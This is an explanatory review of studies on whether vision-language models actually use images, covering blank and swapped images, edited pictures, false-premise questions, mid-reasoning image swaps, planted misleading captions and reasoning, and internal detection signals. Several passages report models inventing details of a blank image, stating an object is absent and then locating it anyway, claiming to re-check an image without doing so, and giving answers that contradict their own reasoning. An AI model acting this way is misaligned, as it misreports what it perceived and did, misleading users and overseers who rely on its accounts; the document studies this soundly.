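The score also leaves out what the model wrote. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, whose procedure the March paper followed, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 mini a blank image in place of a heart tracing. The model described a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and reached the correct diagnosis. It was also right with the real tracing, so this item adds nothing to Blank Drop, even though the model made up every detail of the tracing it described.

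The newest models can behave differently. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) gave nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, a grey image with a question about a lesion. All nine asked for a better image in every one of the 183 cases. However, the prompt explicitly offered that option, and Asadi and colleagues had sent no image at all, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two studies' results is due to better models.

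### Swaps with a known answer

Swapping in a random image changes the correct answer to some questions but not others. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, a perfect model would change its answer half of the time, and so would a model that tossed a coin for each image. Both would have the same image sensitivity, but VRS would be 0.5 for the perfect model and 0 for the coin-tossing model.

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid the mixture by choosing the new image according to its correct answer. They replaced each chest X-ray with one from another patient who also had the finding in question (or also lacked it), and then with one from a patient for whom the answer was the opposite. A perfect model would keep all its correct answers under the same-answer swap and change them all under the opposite-answer swap. These are the results for their five multimodal models, on answers that were correct with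 the original X-ray:

| Model | Changed, same-answer swap (%) | Changed, opposite-answer swap (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Gemma's difference comes from slightly fewer questions, because it sometimes declined to answer.)

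The difference is zero for any model that always gives the same answer, as LLaVA-Med did by answering "yes" to every question, regardless of the benchmark's balance of correct answers. Mistral changed some of its answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so these changes are not evidence that it reads X-rays usefully. The other three models do use the image, but they kept about half of their initially correct answers when the finding should have appeared or disappeared.

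Even this design shows only that the answer depends on something that differs between the two groups of patients. Sick patients' X-rays may also show tubes or come from portable machines, and a model could respond to those differences rather than to signs of disease.

Counting changed answers also misses cases where a model becomes less sure but gives the same answer, as the margins in Lan's tests showed. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) swapped chest X-rays while giving MedGemma-27B the radiologist's report on the original. The model switched between "yes" and "no" in only 4.7% of about 45,000 trials. But the swap moved the margin log p(yes) − log p(no) by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials, which multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by at least 1.6, and in most of those trials the answer stayed the same.

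The few answer changes didn't follow the findings either. The model changed its answer in 4.3% of trials where the new patient's label for the finding was different and in 4.8% where it was the same. The labels come from written reports, and some may not match the X-ray. Without the report in the prompt, the model changed 17.1% of its answers, so the rest of the prompt can change measured sensitivity to the image several-fold.

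A model can pass the removal and swap tests without relying on the image detail it is asked about. When Gurram and colleagues replaced an image with a lesion-free one of a different type, such as a colonoscopy image with a brain scan, the nine models they tested reported the lesion at most 2.1% of the time. When they erased only the lesion, the same models still reported it in 42% to 57% of cases.

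## What happens when one detail of the image or prompt is changed?

Erasing a lesion from a medical image changes almost nothing else in it, so the edit tests whether a model's answer depends on the lesion. Several benchmarks make similar edits to everyday pictures, and others keep the picture and change a few words of the prompt.

### Why a pair can show more than a score

Suppose an experimenter recolours the kitchen banana green, leaves the rest of the photograph alone, and asks what colour it is. The model might answer:

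- "Green", which is correct.
- "Yellow", which is false of this picture but true of most bananas. This is a prior-following error, because it matches the model's language prior.
- Something else, such as "brown", which looks like an ordinary misreading.

A reasoning model can score ten points below its base model on a benchmark for many reasons. The two banana questions, however, differ in only one fact, so a new error must be related to that fact or to the editing. The experimenter also knows that the correct answer has changed, so a repeated answer is always wrong, whereas it could still be right after a random swap of the whole image. Because the question asks only what the picture shows, a wrong answer is a hallucination.

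### Parrots with four legs

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of 379 familiar subjects and then change the number of one part, producing images such as a parrot with four legs, a car with six wheels and a cottage with three chimneys. They checked all 554 pairs of original and edited pictures by hand. The models answered multiple-choice questions such as "How many legs does this parrot have?", and the four options included both the usual count and the edited count.

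Across 16 models, with reasoning off, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. (Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people. They had all passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures showed odd counts, so one unprepared person would probably do slightly worse.)

On the edited pictures, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. When the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing an option, the usual count still made up 74% of errors.

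A model could do well on the ordinary pictures and still fail on many of the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, while Gemma-4-31B got 64.6% of them right.

The models gave the usual count for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 39.1% of the edited ones. Those shares add up to 130.7%, so the models must have given the usual count for both pictures in at least 30.7% of the pairs. At least a third of their correct answers on ordinary pictures (30.7 out of 91.6) therefore stayed the same when the count changed.

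### Did the model see the change?

A model that gives the usual count instead of the true one may have seen the odd detail unclearly, rather than seen it clearly and ignored it. Suppose a picture shows a dog with three legs, and the model's view is slightly unclear, so the visual evidence favours three legs over four by only 50 to 1. If four-legged dogs were 1,000 times as common as three-legged dogs in training, the combined odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of four. "Four" is then a sensible guess that comes from both the prior and weak perception, and a clearer view could correct it.

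Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting alone doesn't explain the models' errors. They kept most of the counts small, and they point out that miscounts should scatter over several numbers instead of clustering on the usual one. That is a good argument against plain miscounting, but a model would also answer "four" if it never noticed that a leg was missing.

Some of the results suggest that overlooked details do contribute to the errors. When the edit removed a part, the models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it added parts. A missing leg may be easier to overlook than two extra tails. Accuracy on the edited pictures was also 69% when the correct count was two, but 20% when it was seven or more, so the parts in some pictures were probably hard to count as well as unusual in number.

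Other results suggest that the prior matters too. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points when the researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. It rose by the same amount when they warned the models that some images were altered and the counts might be unrealistic. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the models apparently get their expectation from recognising the parrot in the picture, not from reading its name.

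The strength of the expectation also varies by subject. The models gave the usual count for 73% of the edited bug pictures but only 9% of the edited house pictures. Insects nearly always have six legs, while the number of chimneys varies from house to house.

Reasoning helped a little on this benchmark. Across four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, turning it on raised accuracy on the edited pictures by an average of 3.8 points and reduced answers that gave the usual count by 3.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but both changes go against the idea of "more thinking, less seeing".

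### A rate for prior-following errors

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, label each answer as correct, biased (it gives what is usual) or other. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 edited images. Some remove an expected part of an object or change a count, and others alter a logo, the look of a common object or a brain scan. Their main measure is

prior-following error rate = biased answers / all scored answers

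Despite its name, this is a share of all answers, not of errors. These are the averages over the five kinds of image (all in %):

| Model | Original images: correct | Edited images: correct | Edited: prior-following | Edited: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | 2.2 |
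| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | 2.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | 6.4 |

Almost all of the errors on edited images are prior-following, but the design of the test accounts for part of this. The prompts state what is usual before asking the question, which pushes the model further toward the answer it already expects. About a third of the question formats are yes/no, where any definite wrong answer is the usual one. On those questions, random guessing would produce a prior-following error rate of 50%.

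Some questions are difficult for other reasons. For the brain scans, Sun and colleagues replaced the tumour area with the same area from a different type of MRI scan. A model that hasn't learned what each type looks like will miss the mismatch, however closely it attends to the image. Even on the original images, where the usual answer is right, the models got 16% to 39% of the questions wrong.

The three labels help explain changes in accuracy. Giving InternVL3.5-38B an enlarged crop of the relevant area lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points but also lowered its prior-following error rate by 2.8 points. The share of "other" answers, which includes vague and noncommittal ones, rose by 8.5 points. From accuracy alone, it would have looked as if the crop made the model rely more on its prior. For Claude Sonnet 4, a zoomed view raised accuracy by 11.8 points and cut prior-following errors by 10.6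 points.

### Editing the details that a chain relies on

In VFaith, Yu and colleagues base their image edits on a model's chain of thought. The model writes it for the original image and tags each visual detail it uses. Another model then suggests a small change to those details that would make a different answer option correct. GPT-image-1 makes the edit, and people check the result.

One question is why the front of a train looks dirty. The original answer is that nobody has washed it for some time. The suggested edit adds streaks of water and darkens patches of the gravel, and the new answer is that the train was caught in a rainstorm. The example shows how hard it is to edit an image so that the original answer no longer holds. A train caught in the rain may still be overdue for a wash, so a model that repeats its first answer may have detected the water.

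Edits lowered the accuracy of all 17 models, but by less than 10 points for 14 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89.0% to 82.8% and InternVL3-78B from 78.3% to 60.4%. The drops are much smaller than in CounterCount, perhaps because few of these questions involve such a firm expectation.

To find out how many errors were repeats of the old answer, Yu and colleagues take the questions that a model got right before the edit and wrong after it:

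repeat ratio = questions with the same answer both times / questions right before and wrong after

The ratio was 68.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 84.5% for VLAA-Thinker, a reasoning model trained from it. The researchers infer that the reasoning model's gains may come largely from memorised data and patterns. But these percentages are consistent with 42 repeats in 61 questions for the base model and 49 in 58 for VLAA-Thinker, a difference of seven repeats on a benchmark with more than 600 questions. VLAA-Thinker's accuracy on the edited questions was also 5.4 points higher. On a separate test of picking out the true descriptions of an edited image, it scored 31.9% against the base model's 16.5%. It therefore seems to read the edited images better than the base model, even though a larger share of its errors were repeats.

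Editing can also leave artefacts, such as a smudged edge or an unnatural texture, which might cause errors or reveal what was changed. Human checks help, but people may miss flaws that affect a vision encoder. One safeguard is to make an irrelevant edit with the same tool. If recolouring the kitchen wall also changes a model's answer about the banana, its response to a recoloured banana is hard to interpret.

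### Questions that assume something false

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, leave the image unchanged and edit the question. They took 258 everyday photographs and had a model find an object in each, such as a newspaper, that someone could mistake for something absent, such as a magazine. They then asked four questions about every photograph. The table gives the average accuracy over all 15 sets of results (ten models, five of them also tested with reasoning), and separate averages for those five models:

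| Question | Correct response | All results (%) | Five models, no reasoning (%) | Same five, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.36 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.78 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | There isn't one | 72.76 | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | There isn't one | 43.51 | 60.9 | 40.2 |

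The last question combines two difficulties, because it presupposes an object that is absent from the image but resembles one that is present. Accuracy on it ranged from 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus without reasoning to 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B.

In this case, it is reasonable to read the accuracy drop as more hallucination. A typical wrong answer to the last question gives a location for an absent object, and such answers became more common with reasoning. The models rejected the question less often, but they did not become worse at recognising objects. With reasoning, they were just as good at finding the newspaper and slightly better at answering that there was no magazine. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the last question involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly.

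The published reasoning chains suggest how this happens. In one, Qwen3.5-Plus describes "a newspaper or a large magazine", then drops the newspaper possibility and works out where the magazine is. In another, the question is whether a licence plate is to the left or right of a street sign. The model writes that it is confident there is no licence plate but has to answer. It considers which other sign the user might mean, then replies that the plate is on the right.

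In the second chain, the model reads the image correctly but then states something false in its answer, so checking only the perception steps could miss the hallucination. The answer may also have been an attempt to be helpful, just as a person who is asked where the magazine is may point to the newspaper without believing that it is a magazine.

Wang and colleagues also found that models reasoned longer on questions with a false premise, yet were least accurate on the question about the look-alike object. Since the question changed along with the length, this comparison can't show that longer reasoning causes the errors. In a more direct test, they raised the reasoning effort of two Seed models in steps from minimal to high. Accuracy didn't improve consistently, and the look-alike question was still the hardest. It remains unclear how much the length itself harms accuracy.

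The size of the effect also depends on the grader. A Qwen model graded the replies and agreed with a human on 95.5% of 200 sampled replies. For the ten models without reasoning, accuracy was 26.7 points lower on the magazine question than on the television question, and 28.0 points lower when a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did the grading. But the two judges' scores differed more for Seed-2.0-Lite, which often said that the object was missing and then answered anyway. Its accuracy on the look-alike question was 68.6% with the Qwen judge and 54.3% with the second judge. That 14.3-point difference is almost as large as the 16 points that the model lost with reasoning. The second judge did not grade the replies written with reasoning.

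### Changing the picture in mid-reasoning

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a sentence leads a model to use the image again. They let a model reason about one image, then inserted such a sentence into its reasoning and simultaneously replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer. The model continued from its own earlier text, even though it had full access to the new image because the software reprocessed the whole context.

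In one example, the angle in a geometry problem changes from 60° to 50°. After supposedly checking the figure, the model still subtracts 60° from 180°.

The tests used 800 pairs of images, mostly of mathematics problems, charts and diagrams. The first image in each pair was a benchmark picture that an image generator had edited, and the second was the original. The model had to read the original after the swap, so editing artefacts in that image can't explain its errors.

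Most of the models come in an "instruct" version, which usually answers more directly, and a "thinking" version trained to write long chains. The table compares each model's accuracy on the second image alone with its accuracy after the swap:

| Model | Instruct: alone → after swap (%) | Drop | Thinking: alone → after swap (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 | 75.8 → 36.6 | 39.2 |
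| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.5 → 49.6 | 22.9 | 79.0 → 26.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.5 → 61.8 | 17.7 | 81.8 → 36.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.8 → 61.3 | 21.5 | 84.4 → 34.1 | 50.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 57.0 → 29.0 | 28.0 | 76.0 → 19.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 46.3 → 21.4 | 24.9 | 65.4 → 27.4 | 38.0 |

(The drops in the paper itself differ by a few points, because it subtracts from the scores on the first images. On that basis, Qwen3-VL-32B loses 17.9 points in its instruct version and 48.3 in its thinking version.)

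The thinking version loses more in every row of the table, but reasoning training doesn't always make a model much more vulnerable to the swap. Outside the table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 20.1 points, while two reasoning models trained from it, OpenVLThinker and VL-Rethinker, lost 18.9 and 23.8.

The models could read the new image when a user message prompted them to. When the user sent "Check the image again and re-examine", the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B got 85.4% right instead of 34.1%. Changing the wording of the sentence in the reasoning chain made little difference. Swapping the image at a point where a thinking model had written such a sentence unprompted also made little difference.

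Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the first chain they kept. On the MathVista problems, the large thinking model's accuracy fell from 93.5% with none of the chain to 75.0% with a quarter, 53.5% with half, 40.5% with three quarters and 29.5% with all of it. They conclude that longer chains detach the model from the image, but a longer excerpt contains more statements about the old image, and the full chain usually contains the old answer. A fairer test of length would add text that makes no claims about the image.

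The swap is also unusual because images don't usually change while a model is thinking. Normally, a model can reasonably rely on what it has already written about the image, if that text is correct. These scores therefore don't estimate how often thinking models hallucinate in ordinary use. They do show that a model writing that it will check the image again is poor evidence that it has done so, and that an early misreading may survive a check that should have caught it.

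### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, added misleading text without changing the image or the question. The text was either a false caption before the question or a false opening for the reasoning chain. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that relies on the image should still give it. They tested five reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, mainly on questions about where things are and which way they face.

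The false caption and the planted reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially. Accuracy partly recovered when the caption ended with "but I could be wrong", or when the planted reasoning ended with "but I think", which invited the model to correct itself. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy. The researchers couldn't write the opening of these models' reasoning, so they told the models to start from the false sentence. In one case, a closed model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

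Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure" to test whether the models answered wrongly because they were unsure which source to trust and had no way to indicate it. With a false caption, the five open models chose this option between 0.3% and 9.9% of the time on average, and their accuracy didn't improve. The lack of such an option therefore didn't cause most of the wrong answers, although models can be unsure without choosing it.

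After planted reasoning, many of the correct answers contradicted the model's own chain of reasoning. In one example, the model reasons that the wrong side of an object faces the camera, then picks the right option. A text-only judge identified these contradictions by comparing each chain's conclusion with the final answer, and two other judges usually agreed with it. The models that best kept their accuracy also contradicted their own chains most often, even without misleading text.

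For those models, accuracy is a particularly poor guide to what the chain contains. The judge can also miss errors, because it compares the chain with the answer and not with the image. If a chain misreads the clock and the answer follows from that misreading, the judge would count the two as consistent.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to see how this develops. They rewarded correct answers and the right format. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the reasoning chains and answers agreed less often. They then added captions and opening sentences of reasoning to 40% of the training prompts. Half of these additions were true and half false, so that the model couldn't learn to distrust all added text. This nearly removed the harm from false captions but helped less with the planted reasoning, and agreement between chains and answers still fell during training.

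Adding a reward for agreement made the chains and answers consistent again. However, combining that reward with the altered prompts could make training unstable, and the model risked settling on shortcuts. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes by more than they varied between sets of training data.

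## Can signals inside the model tell the two apart?

A model that misreads the kitchen clock and a model that reads it correctly but compares the times badly can get the same question wrong. Their internal workings might still differ, so researchers with access to a model's weights have looked there for signs of hallucination. They have tried three kinds of signal: attention to the image, the probability of each word with and without the image, and the hidden states. Some measure image dependence fairly well, but none yet reliably picks out false statements about the image, partly because a false statement can depend on the image as much as a true one. Researchers have tested some signals only on whether they separate right answers from wrong ones, so a signal that passes may be detecting errors of any kind.

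### Attention to the image

The model computes attention weights in many parallel units called heads. In each head, the weights on the earlier tokens add up to 1, so the total weight on the visual tokens, averaged over heads, is the share of attention that goes to the image.

Suppose that early in a chain the image gets 0.4 of the attention and the model's own text gets 0.1. If the text's share grows to 0.4 as the chain gets longer, the combined share of all other tokens falls by 0.3, and the image's share will usually fall too. We should therefore expect some of the decline in attention to the image that Liu's and Tian's teams observed in long chains. The decline may also be harmless, because once the model has written "the clock shows 4:10", it can take the time from that sentence when it turns to the note.

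High attention doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B attending to the legs of a three-legged animal and still giving the wrong count. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models often attend to the right evidence without using it, and that highlighting this evidence makes their answers more accurate. In *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), which tests models on text shown as images, attention to the right passage was almost as strong for wrong answers as for correct ones. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a reasoning model, showed one of the clearer gaps in attention between correct and wrong answers.

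*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that how focused LLaVA-1.5's attention was did not always match whether it answered POPE questions correctly. In about 15% of 100 sampled failures, attention was tightly focused on the right object. For example, the model could attend only to the chair and still answer "no" when asked whether there was one. In about 22% of the correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly because the question concerned the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

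### A score based on the model's own text

*PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida, looks instead at attention to the text the model has already written. The idea is that a model is more likely to invent an object when it relies on that text. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) of an object word is the total attention weight on the model's earlier output, averaged over the heads of the first layer. A high score is meant to indicate a hallucination.

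PAS was tested on image descriptions by three models with 7 billion parameters each. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gets 50%. PAS averaged 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for the best earlier method, which uses attention to the image.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the explanation. On one of the two image sets, first-layer attention to the user's instruction detected hallucinations almost as well as PAS (84.7% against 84.8%), and attention to a marker at the start of the text reached 83.5%. Neither signal is obviously connected to the model's reliance on earlier output. But all three change as the text gets longer, and models tend to hallucinate late in a description.

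*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scoring each object only by how far into the description it came, ignoring both the image and the words. Across six models, this score had an average AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 81.2% for PAS and 81.3% for attention to the image. The gap was wider for Qwen3-VL-8B (73.9% for position, 77.1% for PAS and 79.3% for attention), so attention may add more in some newer models.

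They then deleted the sentences that came before an object in LLaVA-1.5-13B's descriptions, which lowered the object's PAS. Replacing those sentences with filler kept the object in about the same place and hardly changed its score, so by this comparison position accounted for about 98% of the drop. PAS also worked almost as well when they replaced the image with a grey one and kept the original description, so the score can't have come from checking the image. When they prompted for the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier and PAS did little better than chance.

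Position can even reverse the apparent link between attention and hallucination. Here is an invented example:

| | Image attention, early words | Image attention, late words | Share of words that come early | Average image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found Simpson's paradox in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 photographs. At most positions in the text, hallucinated objects received at least as much image attention as real ones. They received less on average because most of them came late, when attention to the image is low. A study that compares attention in long and short chains, or in reasoning models and their base models, therefore has to compare words at the same position.

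The detection studies check their scores against hallucinations, not accuracy, using CHAIR's method of matching words to lists of objects. This is better than using final answers, but it misses wrong colours, counts and clock times. The matching also makes mistakes; for example, Chen and colleagues had to exclude "orange" because the program treated the colour as a fruit. The studies tested descriptions, not chains of reasoning, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether PAS works when a model answers questions.

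### Probabilities with and without the image

A more direct way to measure image dependence is to run the model twice on the same text, once with the image and once without, and compare the probability of the next word:

gap = log P(word, given image and text) − log P(word, given text alone)

Suppose the model is about to write "yellow" after "the banana is". The probability of "yellow" is 0.95 with the image and 0.80 without it, so the gap is log(0.95 / 0.80), or 0.17. The model then misreads the clock and writes "2" after "the clock shows". The probability of "2" is 0.60 with the image and 0.06 without it, so the gap is log(10), or 2.30. A detector that treats small gaps as hallucinations would flag the true statement about the banana and miss the false one about the clock.

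*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap in a method called SAFE. SAFE sets the visual features to zero for the second run and, as the model writes, lowers the probability of words with small gaps. (This Zhao is not the one whose team planted misleading captions.)

SAFE's results are mixed. On MMHAL, it raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 3.55, compared with 1.69 for the next best method, though a single GPT-based judge graded only 96 answers. On CHAIR, 53.0% of descriptions generated with SAFE contained an invented object, compared with 56.2% for the same kind of search without SAFE and 50.5% for OPERA, an older method. With a different model, Shikra, SAFE had the highest share of such descriptions of all the methods tested (60.0%). Accuracy on the academic benchmark MMMU barely changed.

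Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the gap alone could identify hallucinated words, using CHAIR's labels for 50 photographs. The AUROC was 58.8% for individual words and 46.4% when they averaged the gap over sentences, which is slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They report that the word-level gap did better than the model's uncertainty (38.0%) and confidence (40.1%), but reversing those two scores would give AUROCs of 62.0% and 59.9%, both higher than the gap's. With only 50 photographs, none of these differences is reliable.

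The gap also shrinks as the text gets longer. In LLaVA-1.5 it averaged 0.39 in the first half of a description and 0.07 in the second. *NoLan* (2026) found that the two runs' predictions generally became more alike later in the text, so position may distort this signal too. Zhao and colleagues take the decline as evidence that visual grounding weakens, but both runs can read the earlier text, which already contains information from the image. So even an accurate chain will have small gaps in its later sentences, especially the inference steps.

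### Whether the image supports an answer

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, apply a similar comparison to whole answers. They ask the model whether one object is above, below or beside another. For each question, they compute the log-probability margin in favour of the model's answer (the measure Lan's team used) with the real image, with a grey image and with no image. They credit an answer if the margin is larger with the real image than in both other cases.

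Suppose the model answers "yes" with a margin of 3.0 when given the original image. If the margin is 2.1 with a grey image and 1.2 with no image, the answer gets credit, even though the model would answer "yes" in all three cases. If the margin with the grey image is 3.4, the answer gets no credit.

They tested four open models on two sets of questions, VSR and GSR-COCO. Between 12.7% and 26.3% of all answers were correct but earned no credit. To see how well credit separates correct answers from wrong ones, we can calculate the share of each that earned it:

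| Model | VSR: correct answers with credit (%) | VSR: wrong answers with credit (%) | GSR-COCO: correct answers with credit (%) | GSR-COCO: wrong answers with credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74 | 61 | 86 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67 | 42 | 59 | 20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74 | 82 | 68 | 49 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 75 | 42 | 77 | 16 |

Correct answers usually received credit more often than wrong ones, but LLaVA-OneVision's wrong answers on VSR received it more often than its correct ones. A wrong answer to one of these questions is a false statement about the image, so in most of those cases the image made the model more likely to hallucinate.

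A correct answer without credit may still have used the image. Liu and colleagues drew simple scenes and added a written note about where the objects were. In 682 cases, the image and note agreed and the model answered correctly but without credit. When they reversed the positions in the image and left the note unchanged, the margin moved in the right direction in 91% of these cases, and the answer changed in 32%. The image and the note had both supported the answer, so removing one made little difference.

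They validated the audit by checking correctness, swapping images between questions, and having three volunteers check whether the edits to 114 photographs had worked; 108 passed. The volunteers did not label hallucinations. Correctness is a reasonable substitute for such labels on questions this direct, but not for chains of reasoning.

### Correct and incorrect chains

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, followed image dependence through whole chains of reasoning. At each token, they compared the model's full set of next-word probabilities with and without access to the visual tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

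KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is a word's probability with the image and q its probability without. If the only possible words are "yes" and "no", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the image and 0.5 each without it, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or 0.37. If the image makes no difference, it is 0.

In a test of Qwen3-VL-2B on 500 questions, image dependence fell early in both correct and incorrect reasoning chains, but it stayed higher in the correct ones and dropped towards zero faster in the incorrect ones. Attention to the image changed in much the same way in both, so it didn't distinguish them.

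This is the best evidence so far that an internal signal carries information about reasoning that attention does not. But the researchers sorted the chains only by their final answers, and an incorrect chain may contain no hallucination while a correct one may contain several. Harder questions could also produce both more wrong answers and longer stretches of text that make little use of the image. Testing whether the signal tracks hallucination would require labeling the perception steps in these chains as true or false and comparing the divergence at each step.

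Gong and colleagues also trained models to keep the divergence high at tokens where the model was most uncertain about what to write next. For Qwen3-VL-2B, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 43.0%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary GRPO. But doubling the weight on this part of the training lowered accuracy on the four reasoning benchmarks from 40.1% to 37.7%, and raising the weight tenfold made training collapse.

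### What the hidden states register

A model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally, might contain information that contradicts its answer. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from those vectors. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) used probes alongside three scores computed from the model's output probabilities. They call the method the Tri-Layer Diagnostic Framework.

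They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, with the real image, a black one, random noise, and an unrelated photograph without the objects in the question (the "conflict" image). The black image is the main test, and the scores are:

- Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) measures how much more probable a statement such as "The image is completely black" becomes when the black image replaces the real one. Above 1.5, which means about 4.5 times as probable per token, the model counts as having registered the change.
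- The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the real and black images, averaged over the 30% of tokens where it is highest. Above 1.0, the output counts as dependent on the image.
- The Competition Score (CS) compares the probability of the model's own reply to the black image with that of a fixed refusal, such as "The image is not visible."

If the model passes the first two tests and still gives a definite answer about the black image, Hong and Quan call this "visual sycophancy". If its answer is that it can't see anything, they call it "robust refusal".

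An earlier abstract of *To See or To Please* reported visual sycophancy in 72.9% of cases and robust refusal in none. The latest version withdraws that finding and reports visual sycophancy in 28.1% and robust refusal in 47.8%. The earlier versions counted a case as sycophancy whenever the CS was above zero. This rule mislabelled 4,299 refusals, because a model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when the reply is a refusal. The latest version uses a language model to judge whether each reply answers or refuses.

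| Model | Accuracy, real image (%) | Made-up answers, black image (%) | Visual sycophancy, old rule (%) | Visual sycophancy, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8 | 1.1 | 98.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1 | 45.8 | 72.4 | 25.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3 | 99.4 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1 | 14.2 | 70.3 | 4.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9 | 91.0 | 79.9 | 71.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2-4B have nearly the same accuracy, but Molmo2 makes up an answer about the black image more than twice as often. Even the corrected label doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. Molmo2 made up an answer in 99.4% of cases, but most of those cases fall into other categories because its LAD or VNS was too low.

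The measured share of visual sycophancy also depends on the thresholds and on whether the test uses a black image or noise. Raising the LAD threshold from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the overall share from 31.1% to 20.7%, and raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers it from 35.8% to 14.7%. Using noise instead of a black image lowers Pixtral's share from 71.8% to 33.5% but raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 25.5% to 46.2%.

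The probes distinguished the black image from the real one with at least 99% accuracy in every model. This shows that the hidden states encode whether the image is missing, but not that they contain the correct answer, and Hong and Quan now make only the narrower claim. *Encoded but Disconnected*, another 2026 study they cite, found that probes could read the correct answer in many cases where the model gave a wrong one. Transplanting hidden states between runs had no effect on the output, however, so information can be present in a model without influencing what it writes.

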